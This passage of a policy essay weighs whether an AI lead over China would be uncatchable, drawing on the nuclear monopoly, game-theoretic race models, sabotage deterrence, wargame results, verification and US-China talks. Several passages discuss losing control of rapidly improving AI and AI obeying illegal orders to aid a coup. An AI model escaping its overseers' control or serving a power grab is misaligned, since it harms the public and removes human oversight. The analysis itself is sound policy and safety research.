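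The strongest exception is cyberattack, because hacking doesn't require new factories. Bauschard grants that China would gain a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter. Graylin thinks such advantages would be brief. He points to tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, performed as well as Anthropic's Mythos, a model that attracted attention for its hacking ability. The tests show that one American company could quickly match another, but they don't measure how much damage a government could have done with Mythos before its rivals had a similar model.

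### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It had few bombs for most of those four years, although estimates of the number differ. The table compares the estimates in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter from a book on non-nuclear countries that confront nuclear powers, with those in NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*.

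| Year | Warheads in the book chapter | Warheads in NRDC's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The bombs were also hard to use. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 American aircraft could carry them. These had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets, so the monopoly depended on allies. Assembling one bomb took a crew of 39 nearly two days. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack in late 1948, about half of the simulated bombs landed more than 10,100 feet from their targets, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy them.

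The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers had about ten in Europe. American officials thought the Soviet army could overrun the continent in about six months. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might strengthen it. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes this study and the war plans that preceded it. The United States had both an atomic monopoly and a sizable arsenal for only about a year, and even then its planners did not expect atomic bombs alone to win a war.

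Military weakness was only part of the reason the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet atomic program. In December 1947 a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the country be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that President Truman should consider it, but he later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Americans also strongly believed that their country should not strike first, and nobody had settled what would justify doing so. In 1950 the head of the Air Force removed the commandant of the Air War College for publicly recommending preventive war.

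The American nuclear monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more careful. They withdrew their troops from Iran, dropped their demands for control of the Turkish Straits and ended the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 without fighting. During the blockade they did not jam the radar that guided American supply planes into the city, though jamming it would have badly hampered the airlift. But the monopoly did not stop them from starting the blockade. The chapter also acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that they considered an American nuclear response in their decisions about Berlin.

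The American nuclear monopoly also gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to catch up. Stalin ordered a crash program as soon as the Second World War ended, and told his scientists that the bomb would remove a great danger. After the 1949 test, he said that if it had come a year or 18 months later, the Americans might have "tested" a bomb on the Soviet Union.

In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute points out that the value of being first to build the atomic bomb depended on the circumstances. The Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first, but it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered as much in the Cold War. On this view, a lead in AI would matter most to countries already fighting for survival.

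The nuclear case supports much of the argument that leads wear away. The Soviet Union, a determined rival with good spies, caught up in four years. The United States needed aircraft, bases and a larger arsenal before it could exploit its invention, and then lacked the will to use the bomb against the Soviet program. The case also shows that even a follower that hasn't matched the leader can become much more dangerous to attack, since a few bombs on cities would already be a disaster.

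But AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make a lead either shorter or more useful. Graylin notes that software is much harder to secure than large amounts of fissile material, so an AI monopoly might not last four years. But the United States took years to build its first hundred bombs, while the owner of a powerful AI system could run thousands of copies as soon as it had the chips. AI also improves faster. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, a four-year lead would mean a ten-thousandfold difference in effective compute. AI could also help design its successors, which an atomic bomb cannot do.

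### If the technology does its own research

People designed every earlier technology in Ding's studies, so when a rival copied a steam engine or a power station, the original owner had only human engineers to help it get ahead again. If AI could do the research itself, the leader's best researchers would be AI systems that the follower lacked, and the historical record would be a poor guide to whether the lead would last.

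Several skeptics of uncatchable leads accept that rapid AI progress might weaken their case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a key uncertainty is whether successive gains from better algorithms would shrink. Askell and colleagues write that extremely rapid progress would probably widen the gaps between companies and that a leader might use its advantage to undermine the others.

Ding grants that recursive self-improvement could make AI different. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up low-quality AI output, and they had to redefine their jobs around designing environments and feedback for the AI agents. If three people had to change this much, he argues, an entire economy or military would need far longer to adapt. A reader commented that Ding was still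 too dismissive of the possibility of rapid self-improvement.

The experiment is better evidence about national power than about the lead in AI. An AI company can reorganize much faster than an army, and its AI could speed up the company's research before the rest of the country had adapted. Ding could be right that the economic effects would take years, and the company could still pull further ahead of its rivals during that time.

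The dominance doctrine predicts that leads will become impossible to close only after AI has taken over most of the research, so the size of today's gaps cannot settle the disagreement. A better test would be to track how many months behind followers are as leading companies hand more of their research to AI. If the delay stayed the same or shrank while the leaders accelerated, that would be good evidence for the argument from diffusion, whereas a delay that lengthened with every generation would make the case for an uncatchable lead much stronger. Researchers would have to include unreleased models in the comparison. They could also measure how much followers slowed down after losing access to the leader's outputs, which would show how much of their progress had come from copying.

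A different kind of experiment could test whether small leads are decisive by having the newest model attack realistic computer networks protected by models 3, 6 or 12 months older. If the defenders usually held out against an attacker 6 months ahead, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about small leads would look justified, at least for hacking. If even a 3-month advantage let the attackers take control reliably, a rival could be too late even if it were certain to catch up.

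## The case that a race for an uncatchable lead defeats itself

Even if leads in AI do not wear away, racing for one could be a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against an American crash program to build AGI, like the one that produced the atomic bomb. A commission advising Congress on China recommended such a program in 2024. Katzke and Futerman borrow two premises from the people who want to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They don't defend either premise, but argue that anyone who believes both should not want a race.

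### The dangers that follow from the racers' own premises

One danger is war. If superintelligence could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, Chinese and Russian leaders would have good reason to see an American project to build it as a threat to their countries' existence. They could wait and lose, or attack the data centers and chip factories before the project was complete. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think a government might risk a limited attack, by hacking or with conventional weapons, hoping the United States would not escalate.

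Better security might not help the leader. If rivals can steal its research, they keep pace and the leader gains little from racing, but if they can't, they are more tempted to use force. Moving the work to a few well-guarded sites also makes an attack easier, because there are fewer targets to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all. Rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry. The project might stay secret, but its construction sites, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to hide. Or rivals might hold off from attacking because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

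The American decision not to attack the Soviet atomic program suggests a fourth possible outcome, in which a government sees a dangerous rival project and lets it continue. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the Soviet bomb of 1949 did not threaten to end American independence, whereas they assume a rival's superintelligence would. Their prediction of war therefore depends on governments being sure of that threat, though nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

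Racing also makes it more likely that people will lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that if AI can give one country a decisive advantage, losing control is both more likely and more dangerous. An AI able to defeat every other country's military could also defeat its owner's. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to get far ahead before anyone could copy it or intervene, so its AI would have to improve extremely fast. Control methods that worked on one system might fail on the next, with little time to develop new ones.

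Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. They also use the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's simple picture, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI stays below the level of capability it knows how to handle. Tests can show that a developer is about to cross that line, but this doesn't help if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

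People who favor racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant this for the sake of argument, but point out that controlling the AI would remove only one of the dangers. Someone could still use an obedient AI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, and competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to machines. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which better models cannot speed up much.

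The last danger *The Manhattan Trap* describes is to democracy at home. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over the rest of their country as the country had over its rivals, making a coup much easier. An AI built to obey its operators might carry out illegal orders that soldiers could refuse. A race would also force the government to build the system quickly and in secret, giving voters no chance to object. These risks weaken the claim that the United States must race to protect democracy, but they do not show that an American victory would be as bad as a Chinese one. Someone who fears China more could accept the domestic risk.

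### The race as a table of payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the race as people who favor racing see it, which is as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). So both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back.

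*The Manhattan Trap* revises the payoffs three times, as the table shows from one country's point of view. The final column gives the resulting payoffs.

| Outcome | Case for racing | Catastrophic risk added | Decisive advantage in doubt | Gains from cooperation added | *The Manhattan Trap* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
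| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Race | Either | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Race | Race | Race |

If both countries race, adding catastrophic risk lowers each one's payoff from 2 to 1. Racing is still the best choice for each, because 1 is better than 0.

The risk of losing control of AI could change the best choice in two ways. First, a country that races alone can also lose control, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave its payoff at 4 in this step. If the risk lowered that payoff by more than one point, a country would do better to hold back whenever its rival did. Second, a two-sided race could be worse than letting the rival win, since it might end in human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but set it aside. If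 a two-sided race were worth −1, each country would hold back if it was sure the other would race, so each would try to convince the other that it would never stop. This is the game of chicken, and it can easily end with both countries racing.

Next, they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing and holding back now have equal payoffs if the rival holds back, and racing is still better if the rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race.

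Only Katzke and Futerman's last revision makes restraint attractive. They raise the payoff for holding back together from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and might build trust. Each country now does best by matching the other, a situation they call a trust dilemma. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in three. With the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, a chance of one in nine is enough.

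These thresholds are only illustrations, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes. The tables also treat the two countries as equals. A country that was ahead would expect to win a race more often than not, and might value a two-sided race at 3 instead of 1. It would then need to be at least 60% sure that its rival would hold back for holding back to be its own best choice, so the leading country could rationally refuse a treaty that the other wanted.

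The case for restraint depends heavily on what each side expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. Such a government would go ahead, because building would halve its estimated risk of disaster. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would hold back.

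Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think no government is in that position, because a rival's decision depends partly on what it sees others do. A country that races may convince its rival that it must race too. They argue that a race to AGI had not begun in 2025, noting that governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was pursuing such a race. That was a judgment about 2025, and a government can change its plans long before outsiders notice.

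### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that two sides won't necessarily stop racing, however dangerous the race becomes. He models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, where the winner takes nearly everything and both suffer equally if the system goes wrong.

Suppose that deploying first wins a prize worth 10, but that whoever deploys has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. A country that deploys first can expect 7 from the prize and a loss of 30 from the risk, for a total of −23. If it waits and its rival deploys, it can expect −30, so it is better off deploying even though it expects to lose. If the catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 for each country, the totals are −293 and −300, and deploying is still better by 7. The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison because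 it happens to both countries whoever causes it. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if this country waits. If there is some chance that the rival will also wait and both countries will avoid the catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the example, a country should wait if it puts that chance above 23% when the loss from the catastrophe is 100, but the threshold falls to about 2% when the loss is 1,000.

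This is roughly how Tan's model differs from that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. According to Tan, cooperation becomes stable in their model once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He says their players have not yet started to race, while his are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. In another RAND report, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends his game models to include risks that accumulate over time and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

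Tan thinks the race can be stopped, but only by changing the payoffs. Courts could make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, so that the cost falls on the player who caused it and no longer cancels out. He concedes that nobody could collect after an extinction, but he expects the prospect of liability to deter people beforehand. This could work for companies, but no court could make governments pay. The other remedy is to share the prize, so that coming second is no longer a disaster. Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with China would do some of this, but only once the United States was clearly winning.

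### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries that don't trust each other to hold back could threaten to disable each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes this and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would use covert sabotage or open cyberattacks to stop it if possible, and attack its data centers as a last resort. A government that expected this would have little reason to try.

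Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in the idea because it could buy time for safety research and negotiation, but they expect it to work only for a while. Attacks on data centers cannot stop people from finding better algorithms, and developers may learn to spread training over many small sites. Sabotage by hacking could also become harder, because a frontier project might use thousands of copies of its AI to find and fix security flaws. Even in wartime, countries with strong hacking forces have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target. If missiles were the only option left, a government could easily start a war by misjudging what was happening inside a building.

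The threat also works only if both sides believe it. A government that sees AI as an ordinary industry would not expect anyone to bomb a data center over it, and might keep racing until an attack happened.

A short decisive window would make this much less stable. In nuclear deterrence, a country can wait until it has been attacked because it can still retaliate afterwards, but a threat to sabotage an AI project is worthless once the project has succeeded. If the final stage took two years, a rival would have time to watch, complain and negotiate before it acted. If it took six weeks, the rival might have to strike on ambiguous evidence, perhaps before the stage had begun. The country building the AI would have a strong reason to hide its progress and rush through those weeks. A Lowy Institute article that uses Tan's idea of the suicide region describes the resulting incentive to launch an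 unfinished and unsafe system just to stop the rival from deploying first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or an open race would be more likely to end in nuclear war, and they leave open whether governments should try deterrence.

### What happened when people played out the race

Role-playing exercises can include panic, deception and misunderstanding, which payoff tables leave out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

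In the usual setup, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses two actions per turn, such as passing a law, poaching researchers or launching a spying operation, and decides how to divide its AI research between new capabilities and safety. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Late in the game, teams may be able to deploy AI that would transform society as thoroughly as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

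In "quite a few" sessions, the side about to lose attacked the leader to prevent it from deploying such a system. In a few, players used nuclear weapons, and military conflict never improved the outcome. Teams very often stole model weights or research secrets from each other. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, which left no single winner.

Only a few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitators then asked each team in private whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research program cheated. They made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered the choice in almost every session. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognized the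 problem early, built trust over several years and agreed on rigorous checks.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge serious limits. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and their findings are mostly shared recollections, without counts of how often each thing happened. Many players already worked or studied in AI or its governance, and all five conference sessions took place at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

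The players may have refused to delay because they were acting out what they thought an executive would do, and because the game gave them victory conditions to aim for. They also didn't have to live with the consequences. This weakens the inference that real executives, whom one might expect to be less careful than worried players, would be even less willing to delay. The sessions help identify ways a race could go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how likely each one is.

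Running the game made the facilitators more worried about war and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement guaranteed that Western countries could keep governing themselves.

### Agreements and the problem of cheating

An agreement to hold back has to give each side a reason to believe the other. Verification does this by showing whether a country is keeping its promises. Enforcement adds penalties for breaking them, such as sanctions.

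The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to endanger the country being inspected. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control is easier when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the technology is not already used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a project to build superintelligence would meet both. It would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, and no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed.

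Inspectors would have to locate the largest groups of AI chips and check whether anyone was using them to train a system beyond the agreed limit. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellite images with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. Countries could also keep their largest training sites separate from their military computers, so inspectors would see fewer military secrets.

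This assumes that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary business. But companies train the leading models of 2026 as commercial products, in data centers that may also serve customers, and a satellite image cannot show whether a building is training a model or serving customers. Katzke and Futerman also note that verification would become much harder if developers could train such systems on scattered computers or with far fewer chips.

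They doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement, because no rational government would want to restart a race that endangered its own survival. They quote and reject the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that countries must be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that enforcement would have to be very strong and that few people have made concrete proposals for it.

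Critics reply that a rival could sign the treaty, cheat and win everything. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that disputes this view, quotes someone who holds it as saying that compliance would be "near-impossible to enforce" and that "there is no pause button". Aschenbrenner had much the same worry about secret crash programs.

How good the inspections have to be depends on how much a cheater could gain. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 5 to each country, and a country caught cheating in time ends up in an open race worth 1. If getting away with cheating is worth 6, a chance of detection just above 20% makes cheating worse than restraint. If it is worth 50, inspectors have to catch cheaters about 92% of the time. They also have to catch them before the secret project succeeds, so inspections every three months would be of little use against a project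 that needed only six weeks.

Katzke and Futerman would answer that the prize is far below 50, because a cheater could lose control of its AI or provoke a war. A government that trusts its engineers and its secrecy may disagree. Tan accepts that verification could slow a race during development, but expects it to become unstable near the end, when one side could break out and deploy. He would add prize-sharing to make a breakout less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, which would also reduce what a cheater could gain, with or without a treaty.

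### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Washington in late September. According to the White House statement reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The term is misleading because the Trump administration now uses it simply to mean AI.

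Trump ruled out slowing down. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and did not want to "open it up". In July, Asia Times (2026) had reported Chinese commentators' view that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Each side could take the other's interest in cooperation as a sign of weakness, which makes a trust dilemma harder to solve.

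On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether it was working yet.

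Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

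An incident channel could prevent the misjudgment that makes sabotage so dangerous, if a crisis leaves time to use it. The pledge on military decisions addresses the risk that machines will start or escalate a war. But neither measure limits how capable an AI either country may build, and Bessent said the pledge would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

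## How the claim is used against safety regulation

President Trump refused in September 2026 to slow AI down, on the grounds that the United States was ahead. He was repeating an argument that American technology companies had been making for at least eight years. They usually argue that a new rule would delay American developers while Chinese developers carried on without it, and China would take the lead. Proponents seldom say that this lead would be uncatchable, but the argument is far weaker without that idea, since a country can win back an ordinary lead.

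### How the argument reached the White House

In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes his warning that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The investor Marc Andreessen went much further in a 2023 essay against AI safety regulation, writing that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not.

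Andreessen's firm then paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* dates the industry's use of the arms-race story against regulation to the mid-2010s.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that Biden had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which called for fewer regulations and began by describing a race for "global dominance". In its comments on the plan, OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times and cited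 the rivalry in support of every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Lobbyists also used the argument in 2025 to campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. One told the public that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects these statements and several from officials. Vice President JD Vance worried that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, ordering the military to put AI into a variety of systems, said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

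In September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to pace their progress, Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this alongside an August essay in which Meta's Zuckerberg stressed the importance of slowing "geopolitical rivals". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) gives Johnson's and Bessent's remarks from Reuters reports.

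### What the speakers say would be lost

These speakers objected to very different rules, and they did not all predict the same loss.

| Speaker | Rule or delay | How it would help China | What the United States would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2018 | Limits on features such as facial recognition | Chinese companies work under different rules | Its position ahead of Chinese competitors |
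| Vance, 2025 | A pause to work on safety | China carries on | Its independence |
| Moratorium lobbyists, 2025 | Separate AI laws in each state | American companies slow down to comply | "The upper hand" |
| Sacks, 2026 | Voluntary government review before release | Review hardens into licensing, which slows American companies | Its lead |
| Johnson, 2026 | A moratorium on AI development | China carries on | Its competitive edge |

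Only Vance describes something that sounds permanent. His fear would come true only if the United States paused alone and China got so far ahead in the meantime that Americans could no longer do without its systems. He gives no reason for that last step, which depends on an uncatchable lead. His argument also applies only to a one-sided pause. A company required to test a model before selling it could still develop the next one, and a pause that both countries observed would not put China ahead.

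Trump's slogan makes AI sound like a contest that someone wins once. But he also insisted that the United States was leading and "will continue to do so", which describes a lead that has to be defended indefinitely. Bessent's position is the most compatible with regulation, since he wants both accountability and a lead. In an earlier clip that Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* replayed, he said China was "trailing substantially". If so, the United States has some time to work on safety.

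The argument had its clearest effect on May 21, 2026, when the White House called off the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony. Trump told reporters that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Associated Press, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). Sacks, who had left his White House post, had called him that morning. Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

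*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that mostly concerned the government's own defenses against hacking. The disputed section set up a voluntary process in which a developer could ask whether its new model was powerful enough to need review. The developer could then give officials and selected partners early access so that they could find and fix security weaknesses before the model's public release. Anticipating the main objection, the drafters wrote that nothing in the section authorized mandatory licensing.

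Sacks reportedly passed on a fear that voluntary review would turn into licensing anyway, which would slow American companies and let China take the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that voluntary programs do sometimes become compulsory, and a later government could remove the disclaimer. They also accept that a 90-day wait before release is a real drawback. The government might not have enough staff to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months.

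But a company can use an unreleased model in its own research while officials examine it, so a review before release delays sales and customer feedback more than it delays research. Requiring a license before training would be a much bigger obstacle, but the order contained no such requirement. And if China did take the lead for a few months, the loss would be permanent only if the United States could not recover it, and Sacks's argument, as reported, does not include that step.

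The White House released a version of the order on June 2, less than two weeks after the postponement. Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued that even without an order, officials would seek early access to models through private arrangements with no stable rules. Companies that feared government interference might therefore have been better off with the order.

Several officials who invoke the race do not accept that AI will take over AI research, which is the usual reason for thinking a lead could become uncatchable. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and the Action Plan predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards. Such a lead could last if customers found it hard to switch. Arbel and Tokson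 think AI products show few of the network effects that keep customers with a dominant company, though they acknowledge strong arguments on both sides.

People who do expect AGI soon have often drawn a different policy conclusion from the race. According to Transformer, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. At an event in September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating American AI companies. Amodei also wanted the United States to win, but he argued at the same event for regulating chip exports, saying that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

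### Research on who promotes the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has made the most sustained attempt to trace where the race story came from. In an earlier paper, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he called the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a "fiction" promoted almost exclusively by people in the West, and argued that the real race to AGI was between companies, most of them based in the United States. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), he and three co-authors examined how technology companies and investors used the story.

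One of the co-authors drew on that research for the Transformer article. The article's evidence includes newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, company submissions, lobbying and campaign spending, government contracts, official Chinese documents and interviews with China specialists. It describes three groups that used the race for different purposes. Defense companies such as Palantir and Scale AI cited China while seeking a larger military budget for AI, and both won large contracts. Policy researchers and former technology executives, some of them worried about AGI, promoted export controls under Biden. Investors and companies close to Trump then cited the rivalry to argue for deregulation and, in many cases, for selling more chips abroad.

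This argument has not always persuaded officials. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that made a similar argument. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China gain "global AI superiority".

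This evidence shows that many promoters of the race stood to gain from it. It is weaker evidence that they changed what officials believed, because officials also read Chinese plans and intelligence reports. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind "everywhere". The article has some conflict of interest too, because Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which the article lists among the groups that influenced Biden's policy. The article discloses this funding.

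Law professors Arbel and Tokson question whether "race" is the right word, because a race has a finish line and they see none in AI. They argue that the only lasting way to win a military competition would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. If officials mean this by winning, they say, officials should say so and let the public debate it.

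Arbel and Tokson also think a leader often speeds up its followers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release alone that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Like Wang, Arbel and Tokson make an exception for industries that depend on manufacturing experience, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips.

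Their answer on recursive self-improvement is less convincing. They expect diminishing returns to let rivals catch up soon after the rivals' own systems begin improving themselves. But without diminishing returns, a rival could stay as many months behind as it started, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. This objection doesn't affect their more practical conclusion. They want officials to weigh the costs and benefits of each AI rule as they do for medicines, power plants and cars, with an American lead as one of the benefits, and they would define leadership partly by how safe and reliable American systems are.

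### Whether China is racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI. Most of the government's influential advisers thought current methods were promising but probably insufficient to reach AGI. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project. The leadership's priority was getting companies to use AI, which it hoped would help the economy move away from low-cost exports.

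Official documents largely support them. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's March 2026 five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology with many uses more than a rival to the human mind. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) likewise found that discussion in Beijing centered on industry. The government wanted AI to be a $100 billion industry and to add more than $1 trillion of value elsewhere in the economy by 2030.

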